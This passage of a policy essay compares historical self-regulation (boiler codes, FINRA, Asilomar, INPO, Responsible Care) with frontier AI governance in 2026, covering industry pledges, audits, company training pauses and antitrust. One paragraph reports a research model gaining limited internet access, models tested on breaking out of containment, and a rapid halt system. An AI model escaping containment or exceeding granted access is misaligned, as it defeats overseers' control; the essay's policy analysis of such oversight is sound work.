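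A committee of directors might have heard those employees sooner. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, managers changed only after INPO, an outside inspector, took its complaints to the company's board. Directors at an AI company, by contrast, would depend mainly on internal reports, plus the auditors' findings. It also matters who picks the auditors, a question that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) had raised two days earlier.

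Trump called the commitment "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it. He argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily, and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

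The models are complex, as Trump says, but their complexity does not show that only their makers can check them. Two finance professors uncovered the Nasdaq pricing convention from published prices alone, while the dealers' own association did nothing. Outsiders can check much more when they have material to examine, and the commitment does not guarantee them any.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the pledge "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also found the pledge in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

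### The FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives would impose audit and reporting duties on frontier developers. Unlike the Joint Commitment, which a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient, these duties would be binding under federal law.

The bill has poor prospects. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus had been "elusive" and that technology had already made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. This is the pacing problem, though Johnson used it to explain why there was no law at all. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

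### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential talks and announced the resulting principles on December 4 in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from universities, government and charities.

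*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the ten principles from the summit. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for "prudence at the frontier". *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, under the principles, humans should keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences.

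It would be unfair to criticise the principles for not being a regulatory system, since the organisers did not intend to prescribe one. Like the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which were not a regulatory system either, they are a weak restraint on companies because an inspector could not tell whether a company had been prudent enough. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but thought engineers still had to work out who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to shutdown.

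### Three pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic took action as well as making promises. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026).

OpenAI's second pause was broader. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During the pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

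OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now runs frontier training without live internet access. Its strongest models continually try to break out of the containment so that engineers can find weak points. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Hassabis's compulsory test would not cover the move to staff use.

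In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The pause did not follow an incident, and smaller experiments continue. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

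Anthropic had blamed competition when it dropped its promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards, but the November delay shows that it could still slow down alone, at least for six weeks. But Anthropic set the terms of the delay itself and can end it whenever it likes.

Anthropic's training delay probably has little effect on the rest of the world. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That makes sense if research continues at Anthropic and training continues everywhere else. But Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks might be enough to fix a serious weakness. That benefit is harder to estimate than the postponement, but it may matter more.

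In each case the company decided what to stop, when to stop and when to resume. No outside inspector had the right to check. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 had no inspectors either, but it applied to everyone in the field and led to a conference where others could argue about the terms for resuming work.

A company that lied about a pause would still face some legal risk. California forbids frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic, which has issued a prospectus for a public share offering, must not mislead investors. These laws could punish a false claim after someone exposed it, but they would not help anyone check what a company was doing in its data centres.

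### Government testers

Two governments already have specialists who test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities, tries to defeat their safeguards, and publishes research. Its June 2026 study with Oxford University, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. The institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

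The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). His departure left the center without a permanent head while the White House was considering a much larger testing body.

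Neither institute can make a company hand over a model or stop a release. They resemble the RAC in its later years, which had expertise and official standing but no power to forbid anything. The RAC could hold its discussions in public, though, while developers usually give testers access under a confidentiality agreement.

### Money and access

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out conditions for a FINRA-style body in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy works on digital policy at the Council. They think such a body could be a reasonable solution, but only if its founders get the design right at the start.

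Their first condition is that the work be split into three parts, each funded separately: writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean; building shared testing equipment and software; and evaluating the models. AI companies could fund the equipment, but none of their money should go towards the specifications.

Hassabis wants most of the funding to come from industry because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because computing power is expensive, but a committee that decides how much help with a virus an AI model may give would mainly need money for salaries and meeting rooms. A government or charity could plausibly pay for that, although NIST's uncertain funding for DNA screening shows that neutral funding can be hard to find.

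Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose investments they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. One problem was that a bank could switch to a more generous agency. A single standards body would avoid this, but the Standards Authority also plans to certify outside auditors. If each AI company can choose and pay its own auditor, it can shop around as the banks did. The Authority could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself.

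An honest auditor also needs access to companies' models, which companies now grant one release at a time, at their own discretion. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that without guaranteed access, even an independent body can evaluate only what a company lets it see. FINRA can demand a brokerage's records because a firm that refused would lose the right to trade. A voluntary body could require access in its membership agreement, but a company with something to hide could leave.

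### Secrecy and measurement

An AI evaluator, unlike a FINRA examiner, might discover a weapon. A test that shows how a model can break into power stations is useful to both defenders and attackers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think the body's early access to models from every leading company would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Working too closely with the intelligence agencies could turn it into a branch of them that lacks their protections, but keeping too far away might leave dangerous abilities unexamined until an adversary finds them.

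The public would therefore see only part of the results. Some secrecy is justified, but companies will be tempted to claim it for findings that are merely embarrassing. A sensible rule would have companies publish whether a model passed and what they did about any failure, and let them withhold only the details that would help someone cause harm.

It is also unclear how much a pass would mean. Boiler engineers had a physical theory of how steel fails under pressure, but AI has no comparable theory. Models quickly reach top scores on existing tests, evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a company can change a model after it has passed. Hassabis would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, to replace old ones, but changed models would also need repeat inspections, like those for boilers.

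These problems are a reason not to rely on a single examination in the 30 days before release. They affect government testers as much as private ones, so they are not an argument for or against self-regulation.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also expect problems with legitimacy. Governments in Europe and Asia may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. On September 22, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The public may also distrust a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs and privacy, which worry many people more.

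### Antitrust and penalties

In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with them, but coordination does pose a real legal problem, because American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can pause alone without this risk, and companies can agree on a safety test, but an agreement to train fewer models would look more like a deal to limit output. Hassabis's planned standards body might coordinate such a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

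Even ordinary standards can be used against a competitor. In the 1970s an executive of a company that made safety devices for boilers sat on the ASME committee that interpreted part of the boiler code. He helped arrange an ASME letter suggesting that a competitor's type of device did not meet the code, and his company used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. The competitor, Hydrolevel, sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that ASME was liable even if its volunteers had not meant to benefit it.

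Government supervision gives some protection from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, was immune from such claims over certain restrictions because the SEC supervised them. The protection had limits, and the Justice Department still sued Nasdaq dealers over their prices. The three AI companies gave up federal oversight, which may have made their body quicker to start but easier to sue. Congress could solve this with a narrow antitrust exemption for safety agreements, preferably one that required an agency to approve each agreement in public.

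A private standards body that can only expel its members raises few constitutional problems, because it uses no government power. If it could keep a model off the American market, courts would probably want a government agency to review its decisions. An appeals court has already stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC has had a chance to review the case. A developer could make a similar argument about a blocked model, but because new models appear every few months, a long appeal could hurt the developer as much as losing.

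Without legal penalties, the Standards Authority would need another way to get companies to comply. Insurers or large customers could refuse to deal with companies that lacked its certificate, much as nuclear plants need INPO membership to get insurance. Nobody appears to have arranged this yet.

### Can the companies police each other?

Thomas's article in *Lawfare* remains one of the fullest arguments for a supervised industry body, in which each company would have a reason to report a rival that cheats. But the September plan leaves out the supervising agency, and apparently the legal powers and compulsory membership that Thomas also wants, so his article supports Hassabis's July proposal better than it supports the September plan.

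Supporters of the plan could reply that a voluntary body is only the first stage. Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority is a fair precedent, but the Warnock committee had already proposed a statutory body by the time the Authority opened. The White House had a proposal for a supervised AI body but could not agree on it.

Critics of self-policing differ on what should replace it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has long argued that digital companies should not make their own rules and that Congress should create a specialist agency to oversee them. Industry experts would still help draft codes of conduct, but the agency would approve and enforce them. He and Thomas therefore disagree less about who should write the rules than about how much enforcement to leave to an industry body.

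Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center puts more weight on the courts. He told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the risks. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which suggests that companies take lawsuits seriously. But people normally sue only after an injury, and no court could compensate them adequately for a catastrophe. Liability also works badly when nobody knows what care the law requires. Good standards from an industry body could help judges decide that, provided the companies had not written them mainly to protect themselves.

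Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, so good standards would not resolve his objection. Hassabis would give board seats to independent experts and people from open-source AI, and would exempt models below the frontier. These protections are useful for small companies, but exemption from the tests would not help a smaller developer whose customers had come to expect a certificate.

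## What comparison of the cases shows, and how far it carries to AI

These tables compare eight cases, from steam boilers to frontier AI. The first covers who acted, who did each of the four jobs, and why.

| Case | Who noticed the hazard, and what prompted action | Who acted first | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Engineers and businessmen; a factory explosion in 1905 | Massachusetts | ASME's volunteers | State and insurance inspectors | States |
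| Stockbroking | The 1929 crash exposed widespread fraud | Congress | NASD, now FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA | FINRA and the SEC |
| Nuclear fission | Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb | Szilard | Physicists, then Congress | Journal editors and Breit's committee, then the AEC | Nobody, then the courts |
| Recombinant DNA | Robert Pollack, on hearing of Paul Berg's plans | Berg and other biologists | Biologists, then NIH | Universities and grant reviewers | NIH, through grants |
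| Nuclear plants | Engineers; Three Mile Island | The utilities, urged on by a presidential commission | INPO and the NRC | INPO and the NRC | The NRC |
| Embryo research | Uneasy doctors and members of the public; the first IVF birth | The British government | The Warnock committee, the VLA, then Parliament | The VLA, then the HFEA | Nobody, then the HFEA and the courts |
| DNA synthesis | Scientists; the anthrax letters and a synthetic poliovirus | Blue Heron and other companies | Companies, then federal agencies | Companies, with NIST due to test their systems | Agencies that fund the customers |
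| Frontier AI | AI researchers; rapid progress | AI companies | Companies, within outlines set by legislators | Mostly the companies, plus the EU's AI Office | The European Commission and US states |

The second covers how far the rules reached and how long the state took.

| Case | What gave the rules force | Whom or what they missed | From voluntary rule to official force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | State laws that name the code | Makers selling where no state had adopted it | From 1915, state by state |
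| Stockbroking | The Maloney Act | Firms outside the NASD until 1983; investment advisers | No gap, as the statute came first |
| Nuclear fission | The Atomic Energy Act | Foreign laboratories; papers nobody recognised as sensitive | 6 years (1940 to 1946) |
| Recombinant DNA | Conditions on NIH grants | Privately funded laboratories | 2 years (1974 to 1976) |
| Nuclear plants | Insurance, embarrassment and fear of the NRC | No operator, but the public sees very little | Most of INPO's standards are still voluntary |
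| Embryo research | The 1990 Act | Clinics that ignored the VLA; today, embryo models | 5 years (1985 to 1990) |
| DNA synthesis | Conditions on federal grants | Companies with only private customers | 15 years (2009 to 2024) |
| Frontier AI | The EU's AI Act and state laws | Companies that weaken their own frameworks | 2 years (2023 to 2025) |

People close to the technology usually noticed the hazard first, but many insiders missed or ignored hazards. Two outside professors exposed the Nasdaq dealers' pricing convention, and many people who objected to embryo research were not scientists.

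Experts mostly kept writing the technical rules after a government stepped in. The bigger change was in who had to obey them and what happened to those who didn't. States adopted the boiler code without rewriting it, and Parliament kept the VLA's method of visiting clinics. One exception came in 1946, when Congress replaced the physicists' paper-by-paper screening with secrecy by default. Another is the 14-day limit on embryo research, which a committee led by a philosopher proposed.

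No private body found a reliable way to punish people who had never joined it. INPO came closest, through insurance, but it still needed the NRC to shut down Peach Bottom.

The quicker cases had weaker results. NIH needed only two years because it could attach rules to its grants, but for the same reason the rules didn't cover private laboratories. California also needed only two years, because it made companies follow documents they had written themselves. Parliament took five years but covered every embryo laboratory in Britain. DNA synthesis is an exception, since 15 years of voluntary screening led only to another funding condition.

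### How earlier studies chose their cases

Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people already wanted to copy parts of their governance for AI. The four also differ in ways that make them useful to compare. Nuclear technology is dangerous, has military and civilian uses, is hard to develop, and depends on physical materials that governments can control. Encryption is also dangerous and has both kinds of use, but it is easy to develop and consists mostly of knowledge and software.

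The encryption case is also a failure, which makes it a valuable addition to the cases in the tables. In the 1970s academics invented public key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the government from funding such research. It also warned an engineering society that a conference might break arms-export rules. After a public outcry, the NSA and universities negotiated a limited security review of research papers.

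That agreement didn't last. Banks and online shops began to need strong encryption, while the government still restricted its export. By about 2000 Congress and the courts had helped remove most of the controls. Determined users abroad had obtained strong encryption anyway, and the weakened versions that American firms made for export left security holes that lasted for decades.

The other failure Vermeer describes comes from biology. In 2015 scientists called for a pause in editing human embryos' DNA in ways that children would inherit. Three years later a Chinese scientist announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it. Vermeer thinks the 1974 moratorium did better because the field was small and the argument was about laboratory safety, which is easier to agree on than ethics.

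A less formal study started with 20 possible examples of people restraining their own technology and spent an hour or two on each. It kept six, including Szilard's campaign, Asilomar and the DNA synthesis companies. The study suggested that restraint is more likely when the danger is vivid, the field is small, the government might step in, and journals or respected scientists lend support. These conditions fit Asilomar well. Szilard, though, had no threat of regulation behind him, and scientists restrained themselves more widely only once war made the danger vivid. Six cases, several of them from biology, are too few to show which condition matters most.

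Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the scientists of the 1940s, while others look at arms control, international agencies or the safety of power plants. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives people a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of policies that failed, and an easier way to discuss ambitious proposals. That is a reasonable defence, but Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, which would probably exclude anyone who studied nuclear history and concluded that it held no lessons for AI.

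Historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, chose cases to cover different scales: nuclear weapons for national security, recombinant DNA for local communities, and forensic technology for individual rights. Their forensic example is the polygraph, or lie detector. American judges began keeping polygraph results out of court in the 1920s. This standard was sensible, but it applied only in their own courtrooms. By 1983, according to a congressional research office, employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year.

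### The failures that nobody studies

All of these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because the way researchers find cases distorts what the cases seem to show. A voluntary rule that becomes law leaves archives and official histories, while one that collapses in its first month may leave only a few letters. Historians know a lot about Szilard's failed pact with Paris mainly because fission later became important.

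We therefore can't tell from these cases what share of voluntary rules become law, or how often self-regulation works. There could be hundreds of forgotten failures for each famous success. Some successes may be missing too, because a private rule that worked quietly would have given the government no reason to get involved.

A further problem with the recombinant DNA case is that the hazard turned out to be much smaller than the biologists feared. Their rules slowed research and may have prevented accidents, but nobody can point to a disaster they averted. The case is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause their work for a few months, but weaker evidence that their safeguards would have contained a serious hazard.

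Comparing industries that have voluntary codes with industries that don't would be no better. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that the public and government already distrusted or considered unsafe. An industry with a code could therefore have more accidents than one without, even if the code helped.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry is a fairer test, because only some companies joined its programme, Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent.

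Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but the codes did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the codes.

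King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this reduced pollution, using the emissions reports that American factories have to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

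The method had four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A plant's total was E = Σ(w × e), where e is the pounds released of each chemical and w is 1 divided by the size of spill that companies must report. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
2. For each narrow branch of the industry and each year, they estimated the emissions E* to expect from a plant with a given number of employees. The difference, E − E*, showed whether a plant was dirtier than similar ones.
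3. They averaged these scores for each company, giving more weight to its larger plants.
4. They compared how fast members and non-members improved from one year to the next, allowing for size, how dirty their part of the industry was, and how well known they were. (They measured fame by asking business students which companies they recognised.)

Companies that were dirtier than similar firms were more likely to be members of the programme. That alone does not count against it, since dirty companies have the most to learn. But members then improved more slowly than non-members. A member could still truthfully advertise progress, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

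When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They also cautioned that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that the program slowed it down.

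*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used more data and found a worse result. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it. The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of which companies chose to join.

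The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Another method gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents. Either figure suggests that a voluntary programme can do some good.

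One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and kills its workers, while much of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on people outside the company. A company may need only good advice to prevent explosions, but it has less reason to spend money on reducing pollution unless it is forced to.

### What outside certification added

The obvious remedy was to stop letting companies assess themselves, and from 2005 Responsible Care members had to have an outside certifier. The industry had replied to King and Lenox, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. The law had also come to require more of what Responsible Care covered. According to Quality Digest, 87 percent of the program went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent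 did by 2002.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. It is unlikely that both studies missed a large benefit, though neither proves that the effect was zero.

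Certifiers may have been checking the wrong thing, because the original codes required companies to have procedures and goals but set no limit on pollution. A certifier can honestly confirm that a company has good procedures while it pollutes as much as before. Audits of AI companies could have the same weakness, since a developer can comply fully with its own framework even if the framework requires little.

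In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial checking and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation among the features of successful programmes. The later studies suggest that checking does little without the pressure. INPO had both, and King and Lenox report that it twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

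### Grants and investors

The people with the power to slow AI development mostly work for companies. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* treats this as a key difference from 1975, when many of the scientists worked at universities. DNA synthesis companies, which also face competitors that skip safety checks, are a closer match for AI companies than Berg and his colleagues are. Pressure from competitors and investors makes voluntary restraint in AI less likely to last.

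A company can stop work more easily than a scientific community can, because a chief executive can order thousands of employees to stop, while Berg could only ask other biologists. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that they could pause work quickly, but getting competitors to do the same is hard.

The lack of public grants for AI matters at least as much as the role of investors. No agency funds enough frontier AI to control it the way NIH controlled recombinant DNA research. The nearest case is British IVF, where private clinics did not depend on public grants. Only a statute covered all of them, which is a reason to expect that AI will need one too.

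Some of the scholars that Hatz reviewed see control over advanced computer chips as a substitute for control through funding. Like uranium, chips are physical and come from few suppliers, so a government could control who gets them, even among companies that take no public money. But chips don't give off radiation that an inspector can detect, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them. The history of encryption suggests that controls on software alone would not fully stop it from spreading. Chip controls can also limit who is able to train a large model, but they don't make those developers careful.

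### A few fierce competitors

Self-regulation should be easier for frontier AI than it was for biology, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while hundreds of laboratories were soon splicing DNA. With so few companies, an agreement should be easier to reach and cheating easier to spot. The closest parallel is the American nuclear power industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could gather all the utilities' chief executives in one room.

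The comparison with the utilities is only partly valid, because utilities rarely competed and had to share the cost of each other's accidents. AI companies compete directly and have no such cost-sharing arrangement, though a disaster at one would damage the reputation of the others. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but this wasn't enough to make members of Responsible Care pollute less.

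The number of developers may also grow as training methods spread, and a rule that depends on a few companies knowing and watching each other would then become harder to maintain.

### Measuring the danger

King and Lenox could measure arsenic in pounds, but AI evaluators have no comparable unit for danger. In this respect, AI today is closest to recombinant DNA in 1976, when the RAC admitted that it was guessing at the risks.

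The biologists started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence came in. Wallace Rowe and Martin's mouse experiment was useful for years because *E. coli* K-12 stayed much the same. AI models change every few months, so reassuring results about one may not apply to the next. The biologists also paused their most worrying experiments while the evidence was uncertain, whereas AI companies usually go ahead. Both differences are reasons for more caution with AI than the biologists needed.

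Poor measurement also makes it harder to find out whether self-regulation works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made factories publish their emissions, whether or not they were members. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Mandatory incident reports could eventually provide similar data for AI, if "incident" is defined broadly enough and researchers can see the reports.

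### Secrecy

Of the cases compared, AI most resembles fission in its need for secrecy, because an AI safety test can reveal how to cause harm, much as a physics paper could in 1940. AI evaluators must withhold more than the biologists at Asilomar, who could discuss almost everything openly, so outsiders have to take more on trust.

The nuclear record suggests that secrecy is unreliable. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, concluded that important ideas would leak from an AI project even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. Ord therefore argues that developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system, expecting secrecy to give them a long lead in which to do it.

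Government secrecy can also hinder oversight. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how officials used the postwar classification system against their critics, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence. Moving AI tests from companies to a secret agency would therefore replace one closed system with another. Some evaluators need to be independent of both the companies and the agency, with access to the details and permission to publish their conclusions.

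### International rivalry

Scientists on both sides of the Cold War accepted the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments surprisingly easily. Vermeer notes that five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar and joined the consensus. Most participants regarded the technique as a laboratory hazard, so few thought pausing would give an enemy an advantage. Many governments see AI as a source of military and economic power. This makes it more like the hydrogen bomb, which the United States pursued against its scientific advisers' recommendation because it feared a Soviet weapon.

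Rivalry has become an argument against domestic rules as well as against pauses. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri replies that the lead wouldn't last, that good rules slow companies down less than people think, and that dangerous AI would make every country less safe. To support the first point, Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months.

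That figure is from the 2025 edition of an annual survey, so it predates today's models. If leads are short, a country gains little by giving up safety to get one. But a rival that is close behind could overtake a country that pauses alone. Abiri's argument is a better reason to keep audits and incident reports, which take little time, than to dismiss fears of a long unilateral halt.

Nuclear history also suggests that countries may distrust international rules because of who designed them. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The AI companies' planned standards body could meet the same suspicion.

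### Speed

Of the cases compared, DNA synthesis is the closest to AI in how the technology changed faster than its rules, since the health department took 13 years to revise its guidance. AI is changing even faster. A trial of voluntary licensing as long as Britain's, which ran for five years, would span many generations of AI models, so there may be no time for a long voluntary stage before legislation.

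Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend regular reviews that include people from outside the field. Few of the cases had such reviews. A law on AI may need to set deadlines for them, since agencies can be slow too.

### Should AI companies follow the biologists?

Interest in the biologists' example has revived as AI leaders have begun to call for a slowdown. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, an October 2026 report for the American broadcaster NPR, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow that example and described the obstacle as a collective action problem.

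Harvard International Review cites the events of 1975 as evidence that oversight and innovation can go together. It recommends that companies work openly with competitors and lawmakers, and that "speed bumps" be used rather than a complete halt. It also acknowledges that the scientists acted partly to keep Congress out of their laboratories, and therefore calls for strong government regulation of AI as well. The history supports this modest lesson better than the usual one about heroic scientists.

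Vermeer doubts that a moratorium on AI would work without agreement on the risks, and notes that many who signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause ignored it. A serious accident might create that agreement, though Vermeer thinks a pause would still need trusted organisations to turn the agreement into rules. The biologists' agreement was narrower than this suggests, since it covered only two kinds of experiment for a few months. AI developers might likewise agree on a short list of dangerous training methods or uses without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

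Aidinoff and Kaiser see Asilomar as a small part of a longer process in which residents of Cambridge and other cities questioned the rules and added their own, so they reject the idea that the scientists of 1975 governed themselves. Cambridge required site inspections, which the NIH Guidelines did not, and still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. They conclude from this and their other cases that self-policing is "never enough". Three prominent cases are weak support for "never", especially since historians might find little record of self-policing that succeeded. But the evidence on Responsible Care, which includes a comparison group, also suggests that self-policing is not enough.
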